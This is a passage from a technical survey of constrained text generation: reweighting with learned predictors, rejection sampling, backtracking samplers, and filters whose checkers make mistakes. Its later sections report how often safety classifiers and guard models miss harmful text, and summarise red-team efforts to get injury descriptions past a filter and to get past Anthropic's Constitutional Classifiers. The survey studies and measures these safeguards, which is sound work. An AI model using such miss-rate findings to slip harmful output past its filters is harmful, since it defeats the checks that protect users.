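They also tested stronger guidance in simulated conversations. Their formula weights the predictor's scores by λ and the base model's scores by 1 − λ, then converts the sum to probabilities. The student test used λ = 0.8, which raises the base probabilities to the power 0.2, so a token that was 1,000 times less likely than another becomes only four times less likely. The share of words above the learner's level fell from 15.7% with the basic prompt to 13.3% at λ = 0.8 and 11.9% at λ = 0.9. Above λ = 0.9, the text quickly became less fluent.

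Jin and colleagues suspect that the limit of 50 candidates kept the text fluent at such high guidance settings. This pruning may have helped by removing implausible tokens that strong guidance would otherwise have made competitive.

### Toxicity and the worst of several texts

Studies of toxic language often generate several texts per prompt and report the worst one. Weng, Wang and Van den Broeck (2025) did this in *TRACE Back from the Future*, with 25 continuations for each of 1,000 prompts. Their method, TRACE, approximates the language model with a hidden Markov model, as Ctrl-G does. A simple classifier gives every token in the vocabulary a weight, and the product of the weights in a text estimates the probability that the text is not toxic. TRACE can calculate exactly the average of this product over all continuations from the hidden Markov model. But the classifier is trained on the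 logarithms of the weights, which keeps the weights above zero. TRACE therefore never gives a text a probability of exactly zero, so unlike Ctrl-G it cannot guarantee that every output meets the constraint.

The base model, Gemma-2B, produced at least one toxic continuation among 25 for 23% of the prompts. TRACE reduced this to 2%. The average toxicity score of the most toxic continuation fell from 0.359 to 0.189 on a scale from 0 to 1.

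The 2% is a share of prompts, and the share of toxic texts could be much smaller. If every text were equally likely to be toxic, a probability of 0.08% would produce this result. If instead the same 2% of prompts led to toxic text every time, 2% of all texts would be toxic. A million texts with this mix of prompts could therefore contain anywhere from about 800 to 20,000 violations.

Imitating the language model more closely seemed to help. Weng and colleagues found that 2% of prompts led to a toxic continuation when they trained the hidden Markov model on ten million texts, compared with 3% when they trained it on one million. The difference is only about ten prompts in 1,000, so this is weak evidence.

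The toxicity scores come from Perspective, a public classifier. TRACE's classifier is trained on scores from an existing classifier or a public scoring service, so the evaluation is independent only if those scores don't also come from Perspective. A separate judge, a GPT-4 model, also rated the guided texts as less toxic, with an average non-toxicity score of 4.69 compared with 4.39 for the base model's texts.

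### Average scores beside worst scores

Ahmed, Belem and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models*, report both average and worst-case scores for their method, SConE. For each candidate token, SConE drafts a continuation and runs a classifier on it. It then uses the classifier's gradient, which describes how small changes to the text would affect the score, to estimate the average score of similar continuations. This estimate replaces FUDGE's prefix predictor. The base models were Llama-3.2 1B and a version of GPT-2 trained on film reviews. They generated ten texts for each prompt, and scores are out of 100.

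| Task | Average score, base model | Average score, SConE | Average of the worst in ten, base model | Average of the worst in ten, SConE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews | 57.1 | 93.1 | 12.8 | 84.5 |
| Staying on topic | 91.9 | 99.1 | 83.9 | 96.7 |

On film reviews, SConE reduced the gap between the average and worst scores from 44 points to 9. But the worst score in the table is an average of the lowest scores for 600 prompts, so it can be high even if some reviews fail completely. Suppose 99 of every 100 reviews scored 94 and the other scored 0, with at most one 0 per prompt. The average score would be 93.1 and the average worst score 84.6, almost exactly the published figures. The real scores may be distributed quite differently, but these two averages are consistent with 1% of the reviews being entirely negative.

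Ahmed and colleagues also report a "sentiment probability" of 100% for SConE, but this does not mean that every review met the constraint. The caption defines the measure as the share of prompts for which nine out of ten reviews score above 80. That cannot be right, because the base model's value of 95.5% would then require an average score of at least 68, and its average is 57. The figures fit the definition given elsewhere in the paper, the share of prompts with at least one review above the threshold. Under that definition, 100% means only that every prompt had at least one such review among its ten.

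In the toxicity test, the toxicity measure fell from 149 of 400 prompts (37.25%) to one (0.25%). In all these tasks, the same classifier guided the sampler and graded the results, so the scores measure how well SConE satisfies its classifier, and a human reader might find more failures. Worst-case figures also depend on the number of texts per prompt, so they are not directly comparable between studies that use different numbers. If each text fails independently with a probability of 1%, at least one text fails for 9.6% of prompts with ten texts each, and for 22% of prompts with 25.

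### An experiment to separate the two causes

None of these studies measures predictor error and pruning separately. That would require testing an exact predictor and a learned one, each with several values of k. An exact predictor is possible if the base model is simple enough. For example, researchers could train a hidden Markov model on ordinary text and use it as the base model, with a constraint that a finite automaton can check, such as ten syllables and a given rhyme. They could then compute h exactly for every prefix and train a classifier like FUDGE's on texts from the same model.

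| Predictor | Whole vocabulary | k = 10, 50, 200 or 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | No failures, by proof | Failures from pruning alone |
| Learned | Failures from predictor error alone | Failures from both |

The researchers would have to test all the combinations, because the two effects may not be additive. Pruning can turn a small error in the predictor into a certain failure, as in the earlier two-token example, but it can also prevent failures. In the earlier example with scores of 0.01 and 0.9, suppose pruning removes four fifths of the forbidden tokens' probability and no permitted tokens. The satisfaction rate over 1,000 tokens then rises from 56% to 89%. With a learned predictor, a larger k could therefore make the results better or worse.

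The experiment would also need more texts than the couplet test had: about 1,600 independent texts per combination to detect a difference of five percentage points between rates near 50%, with the usual thresholds for significance and power. Ten attempts at each of Shakespeare's 154 first lines would come close, although attempts at the same line are not fully independent. The program should record every dead end. It should also either omit any second cut to the candidate tokens, such as the public FUDGE script's cut to 10, or apply the same one throughout.

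Computing h exactly is intractable for a neural base model, but if the constraint is formal, a near-exact predictor can still be zero exactly where h is zero. Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck (2024), in *Controllable Generation via Locally Constrained Resampling*, draw a text from the language model and build a simple distribution around it, in which the choice at each position is independent of the others. They can condition this distribution exactly on a logical constraint, so every text drawn from it is valid. A similar calculation could supply the predictor for the experiment. With the whole vocabulary available, this predictor would never allow a violation, so any failures at a smaller k would come from pruning.

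The Sanskrit verse test by Jagadeeshan and colleagues already covers part of this design. It used an exact metre check, and fewer than 1% of the verses failed at any k tested. If the same held for English couplets, predictor error would account for most of FUDGE's failures. But the Sanskrit test did not require a rhyme, and its program always chose the most likely token that fit the metre, whereas FUDGE sampled tokens at random.

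## Experiments on rejection sampling and backtracking

The samplers in the previous experiments returned every text they finished, including those that violated the constraint. If an exact checker exists, as it does for metre or grammar, a program can test each finished text and return it only if it passes. Every returned text then meets the constraint, however bad the predictor is. However, the program has to generate more text, and some methods return the satisfying texts in the wrong proportions.

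### Rejection sampling from the base model

In its simplest form, rejection sampling draws whole texts from the base model until one passes the checker. Each draw passes with probability Z. The program returns a given text y on the first draw with probability a(y) b(y), on the second with probability (1 − Z) a(y) b(y), and so on. The total is

a(y) b(y) × [1 + (1 − Z) + (1 − Z)² + …] = a(y) b(y) / Z

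which is g(y). The method therefore has both the guarantee and perfect fidelity. It needs no predictor and no access to the model's next-token probabilities. It even works for the combinations of model and constraint that no efficient left-to-right model can match, although it may take exponentially long.

The average number of draws is 1/Z. Gemma-2B includes the word "amazing" in about 0.23% of its 30-token texts, so a program needs 435 draws on average to get one. Half of the time it needs more than 300, and one time in a hundred it needs more than 2,000. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) points out that the number of draws has no guaranteed maximum. If Z is zero, as it was for the couplet whose first line ended in "prognosticate", the program never stops.

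Guidance can take far less time than rejection sampling when Z is small. *Constrained Diffusion from Binary Evaluations via Learned Doob h-Functions* (2026) tests an image generator that met a rare colour requirement 1.7% of the time, so rejection sampling needed about 59 images for each success. Steering the generator with a learned estimate of the chance of success took less than a fiftieth of the time per satisfying image. It raised the success rate to between 95.5% and 99%, so some guided images still violated the requirement.

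### What happens when the program runs out of attempts

Most systems have to limit the number of draws. With a limit of m, all draws fail with probability (1 − Z)^m. For "amazing" and a limit of 1,000, that is 10%.

If the program then returns nothing, the guarantee holds. The texts it does return still follow g exactly, because a passing text has the same distribution whichever draw produced it. If the program returns its last failed draw instead, 10% of its outputs violate the constraint. A system with both a guarantee and a time limit must therefore be allowed to return nothing. *On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) includes a related requirement in its definition of the task, which is that the algorithm must report failure if no valid text exists.

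*Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) tests factual accuracy and compares abstaining with counting the output as entirely false when the sampling budget runs out. The choice matters most for hard prompts. Suppose each draw satisfies the constraint 50% of the time on easy prompts and 1% of the time on hard ones, and the sampler is limited to 20 draws. It almost never fails on an easy prompt, but it fails on 82% of hard ones. If the two kinds are equally common, a sampler that abstains returns nothing for 41% of requests, although every text it returns is valid.

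### Using failed draws

Plain rejection sampling makes no use of the texts it discards. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2025) presents CARS, which records every prefix it has proved cannot lead to a valid text and excludes it from later draws.

In the earlier example, three random bits must contain exactly one 1. Three of the eight strings are valid, so Z = 3/8. If the first draw is 101, CARS rules out that string, then checks the other tokens it could have chosen along the way and finds that no string starting with 11 is valid. This removes 101, 110 and 111. The five remaining strings are still equally likely and three of them are valid, so the acceptance rate rises to 3/5.

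In later draws, CARS uses the exact next-token rule with p in place of h, where p(x) is the probability that the base model, continuing from x, avoids every recorded prefix. The next token v has probability a(v | x) p(xv) / p(x). At first p is 1 everywhere, and it falls towards h as the record grows. Since p is self-consistent, its values at intermediate prefixes cancel, and valid texts keep their relative probabilities. The final check removes any remaining invalid texts. The outputs therefore follow g from the first draw onwards, even while p is a poor estimate of h.

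The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B on two tasks. A query counts as correct if it returns the right data.

| Method | Draws per 100 valid molecules | Draws per database query | Correct queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection sampling | 793 | 2.06 | 57.6% |
| CARS | 183 | 1.11 | 57.8% |
| Masking | 100 | 1.00 | 52.5% |

On database queries, CARS needed 11% more draws than masking, and its share of correct answers was about five percentage points higher. In a harder test, generating XML files to test a parser, CARS needed 440 draws to find 100 valid files, while plain rejection sampling did not find 100 within the limit of 2,000 draws.

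CARS saves far fewer draws when failures have little in common. If the constraint requires a particular word at position 20, each failed draw rules out only one long prefix and others very similar to it. When Parys and colleagues asked two Qwen models for database test scripts and included the grammar in the prompt, no exact method found 100 valid scripts within 2,000 draws for either model. CARS also needs a test that detects when a prefix cannot lead to a valid output. Without such a test, as when the constraint is formality, CARS can only avoid repeating texts that have already failed.

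### GUARD: rejection sampling from a better model

Sampling from a model that satisfies the constraint more often also reduces the number of draws needed. GUARD, Kim and colleagues' method, first trains or prompts a model a′ to approximate g, then draws from a′ until a text satisfies the constraint.

Let A be the acceptance rate of a′. The returned texts follow the distribution g′(y) = a′(y) b(y) / A, so a′(y) = A g′(y) for every satisfying text. Substituting this into the logarithm gives

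log(g(y)/a′(y)) = log(g(y)/g′(y)) − log A

and averaging over texts drawn from g gives

KL(g‖a′) = KL(g‖g′) − log A

KL(g‖a′) measures how far the proposal a′ is from the target g. It is the sum of the distortion that remains after the check and log(1/A), where 1/A is the average number of draws the program needs. If a′ is the base model, the distortion is zero and log(1/A) is the whole amount, which is 6.07 for "amazing". If a′ writes the same acceptable sentence every time, log(1/A) is zero and the distortion is infinite. Neither term can be negative, so training that reduces KL(g‖a′) lowers the upper limit on both. When KL(g‖a′) is 1, for example, the program needs at most 2.7 draws on average.

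Kim and colleagues compared three ways to obtain a′. The first is to prompt for the property. The second is to fine-tune on base-model texts that pass the checker, but only about 1,800 of 800,000 draws contain "amazing". The third, distributional policy gradient, trains on texts drawn from a′ itself and weighted to approximate g, so the draws include more usable examples as a′ improves. This third method worked best when training started from the prompted model.

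The first experiment used the "amazing" constraint. In the second, a version of GPT-2 trained on short stories received a negative opening and had to end with a sentence that a sentiment classifier scored above 0.98 for positivity.

| Task | Acceptance, base model | Acceptance, GUARD | Average draws, base model | Average draws, GUARD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "amazing" | 0.0023 | 0.416 | 435 | 2.4 |
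| Positive ending | 0.005 | 0.306 | 200 | 3.3 |

Training for the first task used 800,000 draws. GUARD then saves about 432 draws per text, so it makes up for the training draws after roughly 1,850 texts, not counting the computation for updating the model. For a few hundred texts, plain rejection sampling would need fewer draws in total and would follow g exactly.

Prompting alone also raised the acceptance rate, but it made the texts more alike. The next table compares samples from g with texts that passed the checker after training or prompting. Overlap measures how often texts share sequences of five words or word pieces, and similarity measures how close their meanings are. Higher values of either indicate less diversity.

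| Source | "amazing": overlap | "amazing": similarity | Endings: overlap | Endings: similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Target g | 0.032 | 0.365 | 0.337 | 0.876 |
| Trained proposal | 0.040 | 0.372 | 0.344 | 0.868 |
| Prompted proposal | 0.156 | 0.488 | 0.554 | 0.956 |

The prompted model tended to put "amazing" near the start of the text, while under g the word appears about equally often at every position. Its stories also turned positive earlier and more abruptly. All of these texts satisfied the constraint, so a satisfaction rate would not show the difference.

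The same identity applies to a sampler like FUDGE's, where a′ is the reweighted distribution and A is its satisfaction rate. In the earlier calculation with a score of 0.01 for forbidden tokens, 95% of 80-token texts satisfied the constraint. Adding a final check and restarting after each failure would prevent violations and take about 1.05 attempts per text, compared with 60 for the base model. At 1,000 tokens, it would take 1.8 attempts. But if FUDGE prunes any text that g can produce, KL(g‖a′) is infinite. The final check cannot recover that text, so the distortion KL(g‖g′) is also infinite.

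### VGB: a random walk that can erase tokens

Restarting discards the whole text even if only the last few tokens were wrong. VGB, the sampler from Rohatgi and colleagues, can erase one token at a time instead. It extends a random walk that Alistair Sinclair and Mark Jerrum published in 1989. For texts of n tokens, it works as follows:

1. Start with the empty prefix.
2. With probability 1/2, do nothing in this step. The proof needs these pauses.
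3. Otherwise, give each possible next token v the weight a(v | x) f(xv), as in ordinary reweighting, and give the option of erasing the last token the weight f(x).
4. Choose one of these options in proportion to the weights, and repeat from step 2.
5. After a fixed number of steps, return the text if it is complete. If not, run the walk again.

For a complete text, f is the exact checker's result, 0 or 1, so the walk can never move to a complete text that violates the constraint.

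The erasing weight also corrects the proportions. Let a(x) be the probability that the base model begins a text with x, and let each prefix x be linked to each of its extensions xv. Multiplying all the weights at x by a(x) doesn't change the probabilities of the next step, and it gives the link between x and xv the same weight, a(xv) f(xv), in both directions. In the long run, such a random walk spends time at each point in proportion to the total weight of that point's links. A complete text y has only one link, to the prefix without its last token, with weight a(y) b(y). The walk therefore visits complete texts in exactly the proportions of g, even if f is wrong at earlier prefixes.

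Errors in f affect how long the walk takes to reach these proportions. If f is within a factor of 1 + ε of h at every prefix, as the main theorem assumes, the walk needs a number of steps proportional to n²(1 + ε)⁴, ignoring logarithmic factors, to come as close to g as desired. It ends at a complete text with probability at least 1/(8(1 + ε)n). Repeating the walk until it ends at a complete text takes about n³ steps in total. Longer pauses at complete texts can reduce this to about n².

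Backtracking takes many extra moves even with a perfect predictor. If f = h, the weights for adding a token sum to h(x), which is also the weight for erasing one, so the walk erases half of the time once it has left the empty prefix. Without the pauses, it takes an average of n² moves to complete its first text of n tokens, or 6,400 moves for 80 tokens. Reweighting takes only 80 and is already exact when the predictor is perfect, so the extra moves are unnecessary.

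With an imperfect predictor, most of the extra work is unavoidable. *The Power of Test-Time Training for Approximate Sampling* proves the quadratic lower bound and describes prediction error as adding roughly n queries per token. Sequential Monte Carlo methods need about the same total number of queries but can run many of them in parallel. Fewer queries are enough if the target is known to belong to a sufficiently small class of distributions.

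Trained predictors usually break the theorem's assumption by giving positive scores to dead ends, which are prefixes with no valid completion. The walk can then spend time on these prefixes, and the bound on its running time no longer holds. It still cannot return an output that violates the constraint, because that guarantee depends only on the final check.

Rohatgi and colleagues also prove a weaker result that requires f to be accurate only on average over g and does not need an exact final check. It guarantees that most texts keep at least a minimum share of their probability under g. With 80 tokens and ε = 0.1, a guarantee covering 90% of g's probability still allows a text to be about 46,000 times rarer than it is under g. Without the final check, this version can also return texts that violate the constraint.

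### Experiments with VGB

The version that Rohatgi and colleagues tested stops as soon as it completes a text. This saves time but can bias the output, because the walk may not have reached its long-run proportions by then. For large vocabularies, this version also considers only 32 tokens drawn from the base model at each step.

On the task with the letters A, B and C, both VGB and reweighting used an exact final check, so neither produced violations. With trained predictors, VGB's outputs were closer to g than reweighting's, and its advantage grew with string length. On the task with blocks of bits, when the predictor detects a mistake one bit late, reweighting must restart the whole string, while VGB can erase two bits and continue. Once the predictor had learned to evaluate the last bit of a block, VGB found valid strings faster than reweighting did.

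The first comparison in the bracket experiment used the unusual opening that the base model completed correctly only 2.8% of the time. Rohatgi and colleagues ran VGB without an exact final check, so it could return invalid strings, and compared it with methods that generate several candidate blocks of tokens and choose among them by their predicted scores. After the first few rounds of predictor training, none of the 25 settings tested for each of these methods beat VGB on both accuracy and the number of different correct strings. The second comparison used twelve other openings and included an exact final check. VGB matched g's placement of opening brackets more closely than reweighting did, and it needed fewer steps than rejection sampling from the base model.

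In the experiment on generating test cases for Python functions, the base model was Qwen-2.5-0.5B and the final check was again exact. The error in the distribution of lengths was 69.8 with VGB and 92.2 with reweighting. This difference is about twice its standard error, which is moderate evidence that VGB has better fidelity. The two methods were about equal in the types of objects in the test cases and in the share of distinct outputs.

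The last experiment required a 32-token sentence without the letter "e" and used no trained predictor. The estimate was zero for a prefix containing an "e", and otherwise α^k, where k is the number of tokens still to come and α is a constant below 1. Reweighting with this estimate is the same as masking. In VGB, the estimate also affects the chance of erasing a token, which is α/(α + m), ignoring pauses, where m is the total probability the base model gives to the permitted next tokens. With α = 0.8, this chance is 50% when m is 0.8 but 94% when m is 0.05. VGB therefore tends to backtrack when the natural continuation of a phrase is forbidden, whereas masking would force an unnatural one. Over a broad range of α, GPT-4o-mini rated VGB's sentences more coherent than those from masking, and a larger Qwen model gave them higher probabilities.

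### Erasing several tokens at once

Botta and colleagues studied a simpler kind of backtracking that aims to produce valid texts without matching g. They begin with token-level rejection, in which the program draws a token, a checker tests whether the new prefix can still be completed validly, and the program draws again if it can't. Suppose the base model writes 20 random bits and only the string of 20 zeros is valid. Rejecting whole strings takes about 21 million model calls on average, while token-level rejection with a perfect prefix checker takes 40. But token-level rejection has the same bias as masking. If three random bits must contain at least one 0, the string 110 appears 1/4 of the time instead of 1/7.

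The experiments used a trained prefix checker instead of a perfect one. When this checker rejects a prefix, the program erases the last B tokens, writes B new ones by always choosing the most likely token, and then returns to random sampling. After doing this Q times, it stops checking, so the method can't guarantee that every output meets the constraint.

The first test used bracket strings of 32 tokens and prefixes at which a small language model had made a mistake. The prefix checker was a single linear layer, trained on only 792 examples. Ordinary sampling completed 33.1% of the prefixes correctly, and backtracking with Q = 4 and B = 6 completed 92.1%. Botta and colleagues also tested how much the number of erased tokens mattered by forcing the program to backtrack exactly once. Erasing one token raised the accuracy only to 36.6%, while erasing eight raised it to 79.0%. The original prompts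 had at least 25 tokens, so erasing eight must have removed part of the prompt, and some of the gain may have come from making the task easier.

On 10,000 new prompts, backtracking reduced the number of errors from 462 to 200. Top-p pruning alone, with p = 0.9, reduced it to 240, and the two together reduced it to 179. Here pruning removed more tokens that were fatal than tokens that were necessary, but about 1.8% of the outputs were still wrong even with both methods.

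In a test on Python code, CodeLlama had to write 800 test cases. With backtracking, 71.4% of them were distinct and correct, compared with 66.0% for ordinary sampling at its best settings and 68.4% for a method that writes two candidates for each line and keeps the one with the better score. Backtracking's lead over ordinary sampling is only slightly larger than its standard error, and its lead over the two-candidate method is smaller than its standard error. Replacing the trained checker with a perfect one gave 71.9%, so the trained checker's errors explain little of the shortfall. Botta and colleagues suspect that the language model was the main limitation, since it must still write something better after a prefix is rejected.

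### What each method needs

| Method | Final check | Help during generation | Effect of errors in that help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection from the base model | exact | none | none |
| CARS | exact | optional test for hopeless prefixes | more draws if the test misses some |
| GUARD | exact | trained or prompted model | more draws, wrong proportions |
| Reweighting with restarts | exact | predictor | more draws, wrong proportions |
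| VGB | exact | predictor | longer walks; wrong proportions if stopped early |
| Backtracking by Botta and colleagues | none | trained prefix checker | violations, wrong proportions |

With an exact final check, the guarantee depends on the checker instead of the predictor. If the predictor gives a dead end a small positive score, the program may restart, erase some tokens or lose fidelity, but it won't return a text that violates the constraint. If time runs out, it returns nothing. For CARS, the test for hopeless prefixes must also never reject a prefix that can still succeed, or the method will lose valid texts.

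The guarantee covers only what the checker tests. All the molecules in the CARS experiment passed an exact check of their grammar, but RDKit, a standard chemistry program, could read only 87% of them as valid molecules.

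## Tests of filters whose checker makes mistakes

Rejection sampling never returns a violation if its checker is exact. For harm, formality or the correctness of most programs, no exact checker exists, so developers use a classifier, a set of tests or another language model. These checkers sometimes pass text that violates the constraint, so the guarantee no longer holds. How many violations get through depends on the checker's error rates and on how often the generator violates the constraint.

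### The share of violations among accepted texts

Suppose the generator violates the constraint with probability p. The checker passes a violating text with probability m, the miss rate, and rejects a satisfying text with probability f, the false-alarm rate. On each draw, the program accepts a violating text with probability pm and a satisfying text with probability (1 − p)(1 − f). Otherwise it rejects the text and draws again. As with an exact checker, adding up the chances over all draws amounts to dividing by the probability that the program accepts a draw, so

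share of violations = pm / (pm + (1 − p)(1 − f))

More resampling does not lower this share, because every new draw has the same chances as the first. A limit on the number of draws only changes how often the program returns nothing for a given prompt. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) derives the share of correct answers in the same way and calls it the precision ceiling.

The formula is simpler in terms of odds:

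odds of a violation after filtering = p/(1 − p) × m/(1 − f)

The filter therefore divides the odds of a violation by (1 − f)/m, which is 750 when m = 0.001 and f = 0.25. If the generator violates the constraint 2.4% of the time, about 3 in 100,000 accepted texts are violations. But for a prompt on which the generator violates it 99.9% of the time, the odds fall from 999:1 to about 1.3:1, so 57% of accepted texts are still violations.

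An average over prompts can hide such cases. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is of the second kind and the rest are ordinary prompts with p = 0.024. The table shows the results when the program gives up after a fixed number of draws.

| Limit on draws | Ordinary prompts answered | Difficult prompts answered | Violations per 100,000 returned texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 0.2% | 3.4 |
| 10 | over 99.99% | 1.7% | 4.3 |
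| 100 | practically all | 16% | 12 |
| 1,000 | practically all | 83% | 50 |
| None | all | all | 60 |

Resampling increases the overall rate of violations because it gives difficult prompts more chances to produce violations that the checker wrongly accepts. A long search with an exact checker only takes more time, but with this checker, a text that took more than 20 draws almost certainly answers a difficult prompt and is more likely than not a violation. A limit of 10 draws avoids most of these cases and leaves almost no ordinary prompts unanswered.

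### A story generator filtered for injuries

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) tested a filter of this kind on an unusually large set of labelled texts. The generator, a language model with 2.7 billion parameters, read three sentences of a story and wrote a fourth. The constraint prohibited the new sentence from introducing an injury to a person or animal, or revealing that an earlier injury was worse than it seemed. An injury had to be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, and illness and death also counted.

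A classifier scored how likely each new sentence was to describe an injury. The program rejected the sentence if the score was above about 0.2%, and returned nothing after 100 rejections. To choose this threshold, the researchers asked people to compare filtered and unfiltered sentences, and took the lowest threshold that had little effect on quality. In a final comparison on 5,000 prompts, people preferred the filtered sentence 49.3% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference. The filter rejected about a quarter of the harmless sentences, but the generator could usually write another that was just as good.

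For the main test, two people labelled each of 100,033 snippets, and a third decided when they disagreed. The snippets contained 2,447 injuries, and the baseline filter missed two of them. The researchers also tested three versions of the filter that had gone through successive rounds of further training on examples that fooled earlier versions. The next table compares the formula's results, calculated from the pooled error rates, with the researchers' own estimates of how often the complete system fails.

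| Filter | Misses in 2,447 | False alarms | Failures per 100,000, from the formula | Failures per 100,000, researchers' estimate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 2 | 25.5% | 2.8 | 3.0 (0–7.0) |
| One round of further training | 3 | 27.0% | 4.2 | 4.9 (0–10.0) |
| Two rounds | 2 | 27.8% | 2.8 | 3.4 (0–8.0) |
| Three rounds | 2 | 24.5% | 2.7 | 2.2 (0–5.6) |

The two sets of figures differ because Ziegler and colleagues corrected for differences between prompts. The test set has one sentence for each prompt, so if the filter usually rejects a prompt's sentences, that prompt seldom contributes an accepted one. But in use, the program keeps drawing sentences for that prompt until it gets one the filter accepts or reaches the limit. They therefore drew 100 more sentences for each prompt, estimated its acceptance rate, and weighted the prompt by one divided by that rate.

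The correction barely changed the estimates, but the prompts differed greatly. The filters rejected about 25% of random snippets but 50–60% of the sentences the generator proposed during rejection sampling, because prompts with many rejections require more proposals.

People searching for descriptions of injuries that the filter would pass took 13 minutes on average to find one with the baseline filter and 26 minutes after all the further training. The training made no detectable difference on ordinary snippets, but there were only two or three misses to compare. A low failure rate on ordinary text is therefore weak evidence about how the filter performs when someone is trying to get past it.

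### Programs that pass their tests but are wrong

Unit tests, which run a program on sample inputs and compare the results with the correct ones, are a common checker for code. They can miss errors on inputs they don't include. For example, one task in the HumanEval benchmark is to write a function that returns the positive numbers in a list. One model's solution converted decimals to whole numbers, but it passed because the tests contained only whole numbers.

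Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling through Resampling*, measured the effect of checker errors. They drew many programs for each task, kept those that passed the original tests, and then ran a much larger set of tests on them. The share that also passed the larger set is the highest accuracy that resampling can reach. This limit was lower for weaker models, and for many of them it was below the accuracy of a single attempt by GPT-4o, so no number of attempts would have matched it.

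Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts are worthwhile if a wrong program does more harm than a correct one does good. A correct program earned 1 point, returning nothing earned 0, and a wrong program lost a fixed number of points. With a loss of 4, returning a program raises the expected score only if the chance that it is wrong is below 20%. The best limit at that loss was five attempts or fewer for all four models in the comparison, even though the attempts themselves lost no points. The models solved easy tasks in the first few attempts, so later attempts went mostly to hard tasks, where a program that passed was more likely to be wrong. How quickly this happened varied between models, and the researchers could not explain why.

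In *Mining or Synthesis?*, Rao, Yu and colleagues (2026) found the same pattern in mathematics. They grouped problems by how many attempts it took before the checker had accepted at least one answer and rejected at least one. Human experts then re-examined a sample of the accepted answers and judged 28% to be wrong on problems that took two attempts, 35% on those that took three or four, and 49% on those that took five to eight. A language model that repeated the same check found fewer than half as many wrong answers as the experts in the easiest group and half as many in the hardest, so relying on the model instead of the experts would have made the checker look much better than it was.

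A checker's mistakes can also stop a search too early. Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, simulated random checking errors on 1,319 school mathematics problems. With a perfect checker, a small Llama model eventually solved 99.0% of them. It solved 97.3% with a miss rate of m = 0.02 and a false-alarm rate of f = 0.1, and 90.3% with m = 0.25 and f = 0.05. The share falls because the program stops working on a problem once the checker accepts a wrong answer. False alarms mainly lead to extra attempts, so the miss rate has more effect on how many problems are solved.

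### How the generator changes the miss rate

A checker's miss rate measured on one model may not apply to another. Iyengar measured how often wrong programs pass the original HumanEval tests and found rates from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o. Stronger models make subtler mistakes, which the tests are less likely to catch.

This is consistent with the finding that weaker models have lower ceilings, because the two results concern different quantities. Stroebl and colleagues use "false positive rate" for the share of passing programs that are wrong, while Iyengar uses it for the share of wrong programs that pass. Suppose a weak model is wrong 90% of the time and a strong one 10% of the time, and all correct programs pass. If 1.5% of the weak model's wrong programs and 31% of the strong model's also pass, then 12% of the weak model's passing programs are wrong, compared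 with 3.3% of the strong model's. The strong model's figure is lower because it writes far fewer wrong programs, even though a larger share of them pass.

If the checker returns a score, a developer can adjust the passing threshold for each generator. Iyengar compared two Llama models using 19 scoring models. At a fixed threshold, the stronger Llama's wrong answers passed more often than the weaker one's with 16 of the 19 scoring models. When he set the threshold separately for each Llama so that 90% of its correct answers passed, the stronger Llama's wrong answers passed more often with only nine, about what chance would produce. This adjustment isn't possible with unit tests that return only pass or fail.

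The same problem can arise when a developer combines reweighting with a learned filter. Reweighting makes violations rarer, but those that remain tend to be texts that the predictor scored too highly, and a filter trained on similar data may wrongly accept them too. If reweighting lowers the share of violations before filtering, p, from 0.024 to 0.0024, but the remaining violations are ten times as likely to pass the filter, the share of violations among accepted texts stays at about 3 in 100,000.

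With a perfect predictor of the checker's verdict, the exact next-token rule would produce the same distribution as rejection sampling with that checker, including the same share of violations. Adding the filter afterwards would change nothing, because it would accept every text.

### Checking a text more than once

If two checkers made independent mistakes, requiring both to accept a text would multiply their miss rates. Two checkers that each missed one violation in 1,000 would together miss one in a million. In practice, a checker is often more likely to miss a violation that another checker has missed.

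Iyengar had eight language models judge answers to problems from MATH-500, a set of competition-style mathematics problems. On average, a judge accepted 50.7% of the wrong answers. If the judges had erred independently at that rate, about 15% of the wrong answers would have been accepted by at least six of the eight judges, but a third were.

A majority vote over nine calls, each to a randomly chosen judge, did not help on these problems. It raised the acceptance rate for correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5%, but also raised the rate for wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the same procedure accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers and 7% more correct ones. With 64 candidate answers per question, it increased the share of questions answered correctly by 4.8 percentage points. A developer would therefore need to test repeated checking on their own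 task before relying on it.

### Published error rates of filters

Some AI developers publish how often their learned filters for harmful content intervene. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which filter a chatbot's inputs and outputs, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports a refusal rate of 0.05% on production traffic for a later version.

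A refusal rate puts an upper limit on the false-alarm rate for that traffic, but not on the miss rate. A filter that rejected 0.05% of texts at random would have the same refusal rate and would miss 99.95% of violations. Anthropic's researchers looked for misses separately, in more than 1,700 hours of attempts to get past the newer system. No attempt produced answers to all eight test questions that were as detailed as the unprotected model's. This is evidence that the system resists deliberate attacks, but it doesn't measure the miss rate on ordinary traffic.

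False-alarm rates also depend on which texts the filter checks. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the full paper on the first version, reports a rate of 1.50% on chemistry questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, and 26.05% on the harder chemistry questions in GPQA.

Independent tests have measured both kinds of error on the same items. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared filters on about 1,400 items from seven collections. Roughly half the items were harmful. Most were prompts or posts, and some were chatbot responses. In the table, the first four checkers are models trained to detect harmful content, and the last three are general-purpose language models. The last column is (1 − f)/m, the factor by which each checker would divide the odds of a violation.

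| Checker | False alarms | Misses | Odds divided by |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 13.1% | 10.9% | 8.0 |
| Aegis | 18.7% | 16.7% | 4.9 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 4.8% | 34.5% | 2.8 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 3.8% | 50.2% | 1.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 18.6% | 8.7% | 9.4 |
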